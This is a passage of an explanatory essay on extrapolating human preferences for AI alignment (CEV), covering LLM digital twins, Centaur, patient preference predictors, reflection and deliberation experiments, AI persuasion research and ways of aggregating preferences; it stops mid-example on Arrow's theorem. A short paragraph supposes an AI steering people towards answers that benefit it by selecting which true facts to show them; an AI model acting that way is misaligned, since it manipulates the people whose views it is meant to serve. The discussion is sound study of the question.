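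*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports similar results from the developers of *Psych-201*, a newer benchmark. They found that giving an ordinary chat model a description of a person did not improve its predictions about that person. They also found that the later stages of training, which turn a language model into an assistant, made it behave less like people.

### Averages and individuals

As with brain scans, averages can be easier to predict than individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a model, built without interviews or records of individuals, that predicts how groups of Europeans answer surveys. On questions held back from its training surveys, its predicted distributions were off by about 4.5 percentage points. For a yes-or-no question, that could mean predicting 55.5% when 60% say yes. But using the national figure for every group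 gave an error of only 5.6 points. A model can therefore predict a group's answers well with little information about how the group differs from the rest of the country, and none about its individual members.

On unfamiliar topics, even the twins' averages can be inaccurate. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng calculates is about as accurate as asking ten people. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the best-informed models exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) therefore treats twins' answers as predictions to combine with real human answers, and aims to measure how much this could reduce the human data needed.

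Even an accurate average can hide the disagreements that matter for CEV. If Ann and Bob answer 2 and 6 on a seven-point scale and their twins both answer 4, the average is right, but an AI relying on the twins might act as if Ann's and Bob's wishes cohered. This risk is real because, in Peng's study, twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes.

### Twins that make fewer mistakes

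Some of the twins' errors look like improvements. Toubia and colleagues asked people whether they would accept a vaccine with a 5% chance of killing them to prevent a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% of people refused, but only 4% of their twins did. Nearly all the twins also gave the right answer when asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations. Peng and colleagues suggest thinking of twins as better-informed, more rational versions of people, which sounds close to what an extrapolation should produce.

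But the twins also differ from people in ways unrelated to correcting mistakes. About 45% of Toubia's participants supported more deportations, while 74% of the twins opposed them. In Peng's studies, the twins' answers showed more acceptance of hiring by algorithm and more trust in people. The twins were also more accurate for richer and better-educated participants. If Fred's twin gives a different answer from his, the difference may come from information he lacks or from the language model's usual opinions. We would need to separate these two influences before treating the twin's answer as what Fred would want with more information.

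### Centaur

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. They collected about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments and described each experiment in words. The training took about five days on a single GPU.

The researchers tested Centaur on participants whose data they had held back from training. On average, it gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks and 56% for Llama without the extra training. These are geometric averages, calculated from the scores that Binz and colleagues report. Centaur also did better than Llama when the researchers changed a story about spaceships to one about magic carpets, added a third option to a two-option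 gambling task, or gave it logic problems, which its training data did not include.

Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from their earlier choices in the same experiment. Someone's last ten choices between two slot machines may help predict the eleventh, but they reveal little about what that person wants from life. When Peng and colleagues used Centaur to build their twins, it did worse than an ordinary GPT model. They thought the older Llama model underlying Centaur or the format of their questions might explain the result.

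Critics have mostly questioned what Centaur shows about the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour but not cognition, and notes that its developers toned down their claims when they published the work in 2025. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether similar behaviour implies similar mental processes. Researchers at Zhejiang University argued that Centaur had learned patterns in the answers without understanding the tasks, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human*. However, Binz and colleagues have some evidence beyond behaviour. Centaur's internal activity predicted people's brain scans better than Llama's did, even though Centaur's training included no brain data.

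*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) makes the criticism that matters most for extrapolation. It compares predicting a person's next choice with generating a whole series of choices, in a task where the better option changes partway through. Centaur predicted individual choices better than Llama, but when each model had to continue from its own earlier choices, Llama behaved more like the reference model of a learner. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur behaved like humans in similar tests on other tasks, so the result seems to depend on the task. An extrapolation would have to continue from its own output for simulated years, with no real choices to correct it.

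### Deciding for patients

Doctors and relatives already face a smaller version of the extrapolation problem. When a patient can no longer make decisions, relatives in many countries are supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this task into working out what the patient would have decided and accepting that this decision should determine the treatment. Relatives may have known the patient for decades, which gives them an advantage over most computer models. But they often predict wrongly, and many find the responsibility very stressful, as *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* notes.

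*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes a statistical alternative that Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, values and choices in imagined medical situations. A model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what a patient would want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version that would train a language model on the patient's own data, such as their writing and records, and use it to predict which treatment they would choose.

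*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) presents a dilemma for this proposal. If the patient's data clearly show what they wanted, relatives and doctors can read the evidence themselves, in context. If they don't, the model will produce a plausible answer based on what similar people want. Peng and colleagues' results support her second point, since the full twins were no more accurate than models given only demographic facts.

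The first half seems too strong, because evidence can also be indirect. In Park and colleagues' study, the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. A model could find many such clues in years of messages that no relative has time to read. But inferring whether someone has a supervisor is much easier than inferring whether they would accept life with severe brain damage, and a plausible but wrong answer could lead to a patient's death.

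Relatives may also care about things besides a prediction's accuracy. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made such decisions supported using a predictor, but many wanted to keep control over how doctors used it. The other five would not use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. Some participants worried that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care.

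### The cost for everyone

An interview like those in Park's study, together with a new question and instructions, comes to roughly 10,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads. If the model costs $2 per million tokens, one question costs $0.02 per person. At that price, and with the $60 that Park and colleagues paid each participant for the interview and the first round of surveys and games, the totals are:

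| | One person | 2,700 people | 8.3 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview time | 2 hours | 5,400 hours | 16.6 billion hours |
| Payments to participants | $60 | $162,000 | $498 billion |
| One question | $0.02 | $54 | $166 million |
| 177 separate questions | $3.54 | About $9,600 | $29 billion |

The model's short answers would add a little to this. The largest requirement would be people's time, but shorter interviews might be nearly as good. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Interviewing everyone for 24 minutes would take 3.3 billion hours. Translation and reaching people without internet access would add to the cost. Park and colleagues tested the method only in English.

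The data would take little space, and the computing would be modest. At six bytes per word, 8.3 billion full transcripts would take about 3.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, less than a quarter of the storage needed for the images of one cubic millimetre of human cortex. A language model does about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model the size of Centaur would need about 1.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP to read one interview and question. Doing this for everyone would take 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, less than the lowest estimate for simulating one brain for 500 years.

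These figures cover only questions about present preferences. If Fred's twin reflected for fifty simulated years, writing 10,000 words a day, it would produce about 180 million words, or 240 million tokens. At $2 per million tokens, this would cost almost $500 for Fred and $4 trillion for everyone. The actual cost would be higher, because providers usually charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads, and the twin would often have to reread its earlier thoughts. This is still far cheaper than a brain scan, but there is no evidence that the twin would still think like Fred after a week, let alone fifty years.

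### What the predictions are supposed to approximate

Nobody has shown that any of these systems can predict idealised preferences. Researchers scored the language models on what people said or chose at the time, and Evans and colleagues compared their program with other people's judgements. The usual scoring method can penalise a good extrapolation. Fred might answer a question hastily, then think about it and give a different answer two weeks later. Park's method would count the change as inconsistency and mark a model wrong for predicting his considered answer, because it scores the model against his first answer.

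The best argument for this approach is that an AI may not need to examine people's brains to infer their values. A critic of June Ku's MetaEthical.AI suggested using all kinds of data about people instead. He saw preferences as part of a useful model that predicts a person's behaviour on a human scale without tracking every neuron. Such a model could combine what a person says, does and regrets with how their friends describe them. It would also improve with more data, and could start from what language models have already learned about people.

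Ku agreed that a practical AI might make its best guess from such data. But she thought it would still need an accurate concept of what it was approximating, which her program is meant to define. Suppose two AIs read everything ever written by and about Fred. One predicts that tomorrow he will defend his plan to kill Steve, while the other concludes that his own standards imply he should reject it. Both could be right, and more data about Fred would not settle which answer to use as his idealised preference.

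The critic accepted much of this but pointed out that a being with perfect knowledge of physics could predict everything Fred does without using the idea of a preference. He would want to tell such a being to model him by his own standards for what counts as a belief or a desire. Those standards might be easier to learn from what people write than from their brains, since people constantly explain what they and others want. But people disagree about the standards, so someone would still have to decide whose explanations to trust.

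## Experiments on what people want after information and reflection

Researchers can test extrapolation only if people change their minds in some regular way when they learn more and think longer. Experiments so far have had mixed results. When researchers show people that their choices conflict, many revise them and become more consistent. People's political opinions can change a great deal after a weekend of informed discussion, but most of the change disappears within a year. A persuasive AI can produce similar shifts in a quarter of an hour. People in these studies spent at most a few days on reflection, far less than the decades that an extrapolation might simulate.

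### Doubts about a stable answer

The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati have questioned whether a fully informed self is well defined. Suppose Fred must compare life as a monk with life as a soldier by trying each in turn. If he is a monk first, he will experience soldiering as a former monk, which is different from how it feels to someone who has only been a soldier. The order could therefore change his preferences, even with the same information. We could erase his memory between the two lives, but he would need both memories back to compare them, and a person who remembers both may no longer feel the appeal of either. A more modest extrapolation, such as what Fred would want after fifty years of reading, has the same difficulty because the order of the reading could also affect his preferences.

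Psychologists such as Paul Slovic argue that people often have no settled preference until someone asks, and then construct one from whatever the question brings to mind. This casts doubt on the preferences that an extrapolation starts from. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, describe two studies of a choice between a safe option and a risky one. Some participants read about the number of lives saved, others about the number lost, and a third group read both descriptions. The share of the third group who took the risk was between the shares in the other two. One study treated the third group's choices as people's true preferences, free of the effect of wording. The other concluded that when a person's choice changes with the wording, the data are not enough to infer what that person really wants.

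The economist Charles Plott proposed that people have consistent preferences but discover them only through thought and experience. Some evidence supports him. When people face the same gambles several times, their choices usually become more consistent, although they still contradict themselves fairly often at the end.

Economists also disagree about how to recover true preferences from biased choices. Bernheim and Rangel's approach gives more weight to choices people make when conditions help them process information well. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise attempts to "purify" preferences by removing errors, because they seem to assume a perfectly rational agent hidden inside each person. In a reply that Benjamin and colleagues cite, Daniel Hausman argues that purified preferences are an account of what matters most to a person, which the person can accept or reject, and that they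 need not exist inside anyone. We could therefore show Fred the account and ask him whether he accepts it. That would work for the diamond, but not for a conclusion he would need thirty years of study to understand.

### Showing people their inconsistencies

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 students at Cornell University to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Each student faced the same choices in several forms. For example, one screen might show a 50% chance of entering a second gamble with a 50% chance of winning, while another might show the equivalent 25% chance of winning. Of the 237 students who attended two sessions, 26.1% at first chose differently when the researchers simplified the probabilities in this way.

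The program then put the two conflicting answers side by side and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. The students could change either answer, both or neither. If their choices went in a circle, they could rank the options or decline to. By the end of the second session, two to four weeks after the first, both kinds of inconsistency had become much rarer:

| Share of possible inconsistencies | First choices | Final choices |
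|---|---|---|
| Different answers to equivalent questions | 22.4% | 8.4% |
| Circular preferences | 38.1% | 5.3% |

This is encouraging for writing preferences as a utility function, because circles like the one about pizza toppings mostly disappeared once people saw them. The students revised 46.0% of conflicting choices but only 1.9% of choices that were already consistent, so they were not simply changing answers whenever the program invited them to. However, the wording may have encouraged consistency. The instructions joined a student's two conflicting choices with "but", and Benjamin and colleagues later recommended "and" instead.

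One kind of inconsistency did not become rarer, namely breaking the rule that a choice should not depend on what might have happened instead. Under this rule, for example, just missing a much bigger prize should not affect how you choose between the prizes that remain. Some people may still care about what might have happened after thinking it over, so an AI that removed every departure from standard decision theory might remove some real preferences.

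The students' choices were still becoming more consistent after eight rounds of reconsideration, so the experiment does not show what they would finally have chosen. It was also hard to predict which of two conflicting answers a student would keep. Benjamin and colleagues found no way of asking the question that revealed the revised answer in advance. To their surprise, students did not tend to move towards the answer they had given to the simpler version of the question.

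Some evidence suggests that the students were approaching a stable answer. Their revised choices were more consistent between the two sessions than their first choices. In the researchers' statistical model, the random error in their choices fell by about 70%, while their average attitude to risk did not clearly change. We would expect this if the students had settled preferences and reflection mainly removed noise. But the model assumes that each person has a consistent attitude to risk, which is part of what critics like Slovic doubt.

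Benjamin and colleagues also assume that choices made under better conditions are closer to what someone would want under ideal ones, but they acknowledge that this may be false. If Fred learns about one medicine's side effects but not about another's worse ones, he may make a worse choice despite knowing more. Different kinds of reflection can also have different effects. Explaining your reasons helps with classroom mathematics, but can lead to worse decisions when the choice depends on feelings.

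### When people break their own rules

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. One rule was that if you pick A from A, B and C, you should also pick A when only A and B are available. Another was that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer A to C. Participants could let a rule choose for them in a gamble for real money, or choose for themselves. They accepted each of six standard rules about 85% of the time. They accepted deliberately unattractive opposites of the rules only about 10% of the time, so they were not just agreeing to whatever they saw.

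The participants then chose between gambles. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers pointed out a conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the conflict unresolved in 37%.

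These results bear on June Ku's proposal to extrapolate what people want using their own standards for how to decide. When participants resolved a conflict between a rule and a choice by keeping only one, they kept the rule over three times as often, which suggests that people treat such standards as having authority over particular choices. But in more than a third of cases they kept both, and in those cases their standards did not determine what they wanted.

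The pattern also varies between rules. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data to compare how often people revised their choices to fit a standard rule and to fit its opposite. They found a reliable difference for only two of the six rules, the two described above. They then tested the first of these on 451 people online. 78% accepted the rule, but 51% accepted its opposite. Participants who had broken the rule corrected an average of 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The effect appeared again, but it was much smaller than in the original laboratory study.

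Independence, one rule that failed the stricter analysis, is central to expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Under this rule, if you prefer one gamble to another, you should still prefer it when both are mixed with the same third gamble. In a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Amos Tversky, which Benjamin and colleagues review, participants read one argument for the rule and one against it. They found the argument against it more convincing, although in one of the two problems most of them chose as the rule requires.

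Someone who leaves a violation uncorrected may have understood the rule and rejected it, or may have failed to see the conflict, which Bayle and colleagues think is likely for the more complicated rules. An extrapolation should keep the choice as a preference in the first case, but correct it in the second if it was a mistake. Explaining the rule more thoroughly could help to distinguish the two cases, but it also puts more pressure on the person to agree. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes both main approaches in this research as involving some sort of education or preaching.

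### A weekend of deliberation

Gambles are convenient to study because people can check their choices against the rules of decision theory. Political questions have no such rules, and people also disagree about the facts. The political scientist James Fishkin developed Deliberative Polling to find out what the public would think about an issue under good conditions for considering it. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) describe an American example in detail in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*

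In September 2019, 523 registered voters from around the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas at an event called America in One Room. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Before the discussions they received briefing materials that experts with opposing views had checked for balance. They met in moderated groups of about 13 and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another. They confidentially rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10 before the event and again at the end, and did not have to reach agreement. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions but did not attend.

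Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* that Republicans and Democrats started far apart on 26 of the proposals, with many people at opposite ends of the scale. The parties' average ratings moved closer together on 20 of the 26. Some changes were as large as 40 percentage points, among Republicans on the strictest immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious redistribution plans. Participants moved to the right on economic questions and to the left on the other four topics. The control group hardly changed.

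Ten months later, participants had moved most of the way back to their original opinions, and the remaining change was no longer clear compared with the control group. Fishkin and colleagues do not see this as a failure, because they want to know what people think when the arguments are fresh in their minds. They expect people to forget the details and return to their usual friends and news sources.

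That is a reasonable answer if the aim is to advise a government, but an AI extrapolating Fred's preferences would need a reason to count his opinion on Sunday over his opinion in July, or the reverse. On Sunday, he has just heard both sides and can remember the arguments. By July he has forgotten some of them, but he has also had time to live with his conclusions and learn from new events. If the AI simulated fifty years of reflection, it would also have to decide whether the simulated Fred forgets things.

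The weekend seems to have affected which presidential candidate participants supported a year later, though their opinions on policy showed little lasting effect. Shortly before the 2020 election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this difference to the participants' greater engagement with politics.

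Discussion also seems to matter more than information. In earlier Deliberative Polls that tested the parts of deliberation separately, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. If this holds generally, an extrapolation that only adds facts to a model of Fred will miss most of the effect of deliberation. It would also have to include other people for him to talk to, as Yudkowsky's phrase about growing up farther together requires. Fred's conclusions might then depend on who those people were.

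### Calculating what an informed public would want

Larry Bartels, Scott Althaus and Martin Gilens have estimated informed opinion without bringing anyone together. Their statistical approach is the closest existing thing to computing idealised preferences for a whole population. In its basic form, it works as follows:

1. Ask a sample of people for their opinion on some question, give them a short quiz about politics, and record characteristics such as age, income, education and party.
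2. Fit a statistical model that predicts each person's opinion from their characteristics and their quiz score. The model lets knowledge have a different effect in different groups, so it can move rich and poor people in opposite directions.
3. Give everyone the highest quiz score, leave their other characteristics unchanged, and use the model to predict their opinions again.
4. Average the new predictions and compare the result with actual opinion.

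If *x* stands for someone's characteristics and *k* for their knowledge, from 0 to 1, a simple version of the model is

*P*(support) = *f*(*a* + *bx* + *ck* + *dxk*),

where *f* turns the total into a probability. The last term lets the effect of knowledge depend on who the person is. The third step sets *k* to 1 for everybody.

For example, suppose a town votes on a new tax, and half its people rent their homes while half own them. In each group, 30% are well informed. A survey finds this level of support:

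| | Less informed | Well informed | Actual support | Estimated support if all were well informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 40% | 60% | 46% | 60% |
| Owners | 50% | 45% | 48.5% | 45% |
| Whole town | 45% | 52.5% | 47.25% | 52.5% |

The town would reject the tax, but the method predicts that an informed town would narrowly approve it. An ordinary computer can do the calculation almost instantly using a few thousand survey answers.

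The prediction depends on the assumption that less informed renters would think like well-informed renters if they learned more. But the two groups may differ in ways that the survey did not measure. Perhaps renters who follow politics closely are more public-spirited and support the tax for that reason, in which case teaching other renters about politics would not change their minds. This is a serious worry because information alone has little effect in Deliberative Polls. These polls could also help to test the method, because they survey the same people before and after they learn about an issue.

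Even if the assumption is right, the method covers only part of idealisation. It can estimate what people would want if they knew as much as the best-informed people in the survey, but not what they would want if they knew more or had thought for years. It also gives only an average for people with similar characteristics. If Fred rents his home and knows little about politics, the method estimates a 60% chance that he would support the tax if he knew more, but we can't tell from this whether he is among the other 40%. A digital twin could use far more information about him, but we would need to test it on people who had later changed their minds, rather than on their initial answers.

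### Telling reflection from persuasion

People can also change their minds because someone has argued skilfully for one side. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people whose job or hobby is persuasion, in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points more, and the AI systems by over 12 points more.

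Much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The AI was 4.2 points more persuasive without these limits than with them. Anyone who simulates a person's reflection has to decide how quickly information arrives and who supplies it, and these choices could change the result.

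The accuracy of claims mattered less to persuasion than their number. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of conversations, such as those with coached debaters. The average number of factual claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion between groups, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. Thirteen groups are too few to draw a firm conclusion from the gap between these figures, but other evidence points the same way. Participants were as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, and their suspicion that their conversation partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how often the partner had done so.

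These effects faded too. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The opinions people formed at America in One Room also faded, so we cannot identify persuasion by how quickly its effects fade. We also cannot rely on whether people feel they have learned something.

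Sobel's standard, that an improvement should give someone a more accurate grasp of their options, separates the two in principle. But if people cannot recognise inaccurate claims, somebody else has to check them. Even true claims can mislead if those favouring one side are left out. One could simulate Fred several times, with equally skilled persuaders arguing each side in different orders. If he usually agreed with whoever spoke last, we would learn about his suggestibility but little about his idealised preferences. If he reached the same conclusion whatever the order, that would be better evidence that the conclusion was his own.

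This problem is worse when the same AI supplies the information and acts on the result. The AI could steer people towards an answer that benefits it by choosing which true facts to show them, and those people might still sincerely report that they had thought the matter through.

### The case against treating preferences as basic

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that AI researchers should stop treating preferences as the foundation of alignment. They think people construct preferences from their reasons and values, so a list of preferences leaves out the most important part. Suppose Fred has to choose between a job near his elderly mother and a more interesting one abroad. He cares about loyalty and about doing good work, but may have no fixed way to weigh one against the other. If he is undecided, and would still be undecided if the job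 abroad paid slightly more, we can't represent his attitude by giving each job a single number. Even a person with consistent preferences may want something terrible, and expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable.

Tan and colleagues also point out that preferences change over time and depend on the situation. They propose that an AI should instead meet standards that suit its role. An AI assistant, for example, should meet the standards for a good assistant that everyone affected has negotiated and agreed on. Different systems could follow different standards, and nobody would have to work out what humanity as a whole wants.

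A defender of idealised preferences can accept much of this. Extrapolation does not treat present preferences as basic either, and methods like Ku's and Sotala's try to model the standards and values behind them. The result also doesn't have to be a complete ranking. Yudkowsky's measures of spread and muddle allow for the result that Fred has no definite answer, which may also be true of the choice between the two jobs.

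The defender can also ask how people should agree on the standards for a good assistant. If they negotiate while misinformed, or after talking to a very persuasive AI, the standards may reflect their mistakes. Asking what standards they would accept with good information and time to think is again asking about their idealised preferences, this time about rules for AI systems.

But that question is easier to answer than CEV's. People can discuss what an assistant should do, try the resulting rules for a year and then change them, without predicting what they would want after fifty years of study. Defending the longer extrapolation would require showing that Fred would reach similar conclusions by different reasonable routes, such as reading the same books in another order or arguing with different friends. These experiments do not test this, because each took its participants through much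 the same process of reflection.

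## Whose preferences count, and how they could be combined fairly

Even if an AI could predict exactly what Fred would want after fifty years of study, it would still need to know whose wishes count besides his and what to do when people's wishes conflict. Idealised preferences cannot settle these questions, because the AI's builders must first decide whose preferences to consult. CEV includes every living human and acts only where their extrapolated wishes cohere, and critics dispute both choices. Resolving conflicts also requires comparing how much different people care, and nobody has found a neutral scale for that.

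### Why everyone alive?

Yudkowsky's restatement of CEV on Arbital includes all living humans mainly because people who disagree could accept that choice in advance. Suppose Alice wants the AI to extrapolate only her volition. Carol and Dennis have no reason to prefer hers to Bob's unless they expect it to agree better with their own, so counting everyone is the obvious compromise. This also includes people who have no power over the project but will live in the future it creates, such as young children and isolated tribes who have never heard of AI.

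Yudkowsky leaves out the dead because the living are a simple group that includes everyone in today's politics. If the living would want to count the dead after enough reflection, the AI can add them later. If the dead had equal votes, the living would have less than a tenth of the total, because over 100 billion people have lived.

He gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals. First, it might be a mistake to count them, and if it isn't, our extrapolated volitions will include them anyway. Second, animals' extrapolated volitions might include something terrible, such as ruling over other animals that suffer. Third, it seems fairer for people who care about animals to use some of their own influence to protect them, since other people may not share their concern.

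The risks of a mistake and of terrible wishes are reasons to exclude animals, but as Yudkowsky recognises, they are equally good reasons to extrapolate only the people who build the AI. Only the argument from fairness applies differently to animals and to other humans, because other humans can support the project or get angry if it ignores them, and animals can't. Infants can't either, but Yudkowsky includes them, partly because they will be present in the future, which is also true of many animals.

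In a comment on Arbital, a reader argues that giving every living person equal weight is not a natural default. A rich person might propose weighting people by their present influence, and a parent of many children might want votes for future generations. If the aim is to avoid conflict, the obvious rule might be to give each person just enough influence that they have no reason to fight the project. Equal votes would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator. The reader compares the choice to that of someone who becomes dictator of the world tomorrow and could either divide all resources equally or leave them where they are. People could reasonably object to either. Equal weight therefore needs a moral defence, although the argument doesn't show that another rule is better.

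### Animals and digital minds

The case for including every sentient being starts from an analogy between excluding animals and excluding some humans. Most of us would not accept applying CEV only to men, or only to the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. After long reflection, they might care about everyone else as much as themselves, but we would not want to risk that they wouldn't. Animals face the same risk if only humans count, and factory farming suggests that it is serious.

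A civilisation that spreads through space could cause enormous harm if it took wild animals to other planets or ran vast numbers of conscious programs. Copying a program takes few resources, and its owner might not realise that it suffers. If the preferences of these animals and programs counted, their wish to stop suffering would directly affect what the AI does.

Future beings are harder to include. If the AI served everyone who would exist after its next action, it would have an incentive to create huge numbers of simple, easily pleased digital minds. Supporters of the wider base therefore suggest counting new beings only once they exist, so that those who already count decide which beings to create. This removes the AI's incentive, but a group of people could still gain influence by creating billions of digital minds that agree with them.

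Large numbers are also a problem if animals' preferences count. There may be a billion insects for every human, so if insects are sentient and have equal votes, human preferences would hardly matter. One could give simpler minds less weight, but someone would have to choose the weights. Predators might also want violence, though their prey would presumably care more about preventing it.

Even supporters of counting non-humans' preferences are unsure whether anyone should try it in practice. People who want only humans to count might fight the project. An AI that valued digital minds but misjudged what hurts them could also create a great many that suffer.

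### Strong wishes and common wishes

Under CEV, a minority could protect animals even if most people didn't care about them. Yudkowsky expects that few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence can provide for everyone, so a small group that strongly opposes the harm should be able to prevent it.

CEV's rule about coherence takes account of how strong and clear preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. In 2004, Yudkowsky gave the example that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference of 60%. He gave no formula. If we simply added up points, with each person in the larger group caring 1 point and each person in the smaller group caring 7, the smaller group would win by 70 to 60 for every hundred people. If its members cared only 5 points each, it would lose by 60 to 50. The AI would therefore need a fairly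 accurate way to measure how much people care.

The rule also makes it easier to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

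He expected a good deal of coherence, partly because some disagreements come from factual errors or poor reasoning, which extrapolation should remove. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out, because enemies want opposite things, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. The Deliberative Poll in Dallas offers modest support, since it brought the two parties closer, though most of the change faded.

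If people's wishes about pizza toppings do not cohere, the AI should leave pizza toppings alone. If their wishes do not cohere on anything, Yudkowsky would suspect a flaw in the method and allow its designers to try another definition. He suggested a limit of about three attempts, because designers who kept trying could stop when they got an answer they liked.

Yudkowsky had doubts about the rule within two days of writing it. If an AI always requires compromise, people will find it hard to replace that requirement, since they would have to compromise on how to replace it. He therefore decided that the rules about coherence and influence might not belong in the first version of CEV.

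### When most people want something terrible

A strong majority could still do great harm. Yudkowsky imagined a case in which only 20% of people care about fairness after extrapolation. The other 80% might allow anyone with a computer to create conscious beings and torture them, and might also take away the minority's votes. He considered this a real possibility, but thought that designers who ruled it out in advance would be imposing their own values on everyone.

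His suggestion in 2004 was that a "Last Judge" might look at the outcome and answer only yes or no. The later proposal on Arbital gives this job to the people who contributed to the project, after extrapolating them too:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone alive, ignoring any worries they have about the check.
2. It extrapolates the contributors, weighted by how much each contributed, and asks whether they accept the result. They can reject it only for being too horrible to allow, not because they expect something better if they refuse.
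3. If they accept, the AI acts on the result.
4. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again. This time it leaves out any part of a person's extrapolated decision-making that, given unchecked power, would ignore other people's wishes and welfare.
5. The contributors vote on this fallback. If they reject it as well, the AI shuts down.

The fallback is meant to be hard to object to. If Fred thinks it is fine for powerful people to ignore everyone else, he has little reason to complain when the contributors ignore that part of him. The contributors cannot edit the result, so they choose among at most three outcomes. But they still have a veto that nobody else has, and those who contributed most hold the largest share of it.

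The two kinds of check protect against different errors. A Last Judge from today might reject real moral progress. Most Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by interracial marriage, and ancient Greeks might have rejected a future without glorious deaths in battle. Extrapolated contributors should be less likely to make this mistake. But the same method produces both their verdict and the result they are judging. If the method distorts everyone's values in the same way, they will approve the distorted result, while an ordinary person might notice the distortion.

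### Arrow's theorem

Suppose the AI knows only how each person ranks the options, and not how much they care. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that, with at least three options, no rule for combining the rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule turns any set of individual rankings into one complete ranking, without circles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the combined ranking.
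- The combined order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No person's preferences always decide the result, whatever everyone else wants.

Majority voting can produce circles, as it did with the three brain systems and the pizza toppings. A points system avoids circles but breaks the condition about pairs of options. Suppose five people each give 2 points to their favourite topping and 1 to their next choice. Three of them rank onions above pineapple above mushrooms, and two rank pineapple above mushrooms above onions. Pineapple gets 7 points, onions 6 and mushrooms 2. If the restaurant runs out of mushrooms and everyone gives a single point to their favourite of the other two, onions beat pineapple by 3 to 2, even though nobody has changed their mind about onions or pineapple.

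CEV can avoid part of the problem because it doesn't have to rank everything. An AI that acted only on unanimous preferences would meet the other three conditions, but a single person could block almost any action. To let strong wishes outweigh weak ones, the AI needs utilities as well as rankings. Ranking options by everyone's total utility never produces a circular order, and the order of two options depends only on their own totals.

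But the AI can add people's utilities only if they are on a common scale, which people's choices do not provide. If it cannot compare one person's utilities with another's, Arrow's result applies again.

### Two scales, two answers

One could choose a scale by a mathematical rule. Suppose Ann and Bob have to agree on a use for an empty building. In the table, their utilities come first, followed by the totals under two rules:

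| | Theatre | Library | Gym | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total with equal ranges | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total with equal variances | 2.38 | 2.24 | 2 | 0 |

One rule scales each person's numbers so that the distance between their best and worst options is the same for everyone. Ann's and Bob's numbers already run from 0 to 1, so we just add them, and the library wins.

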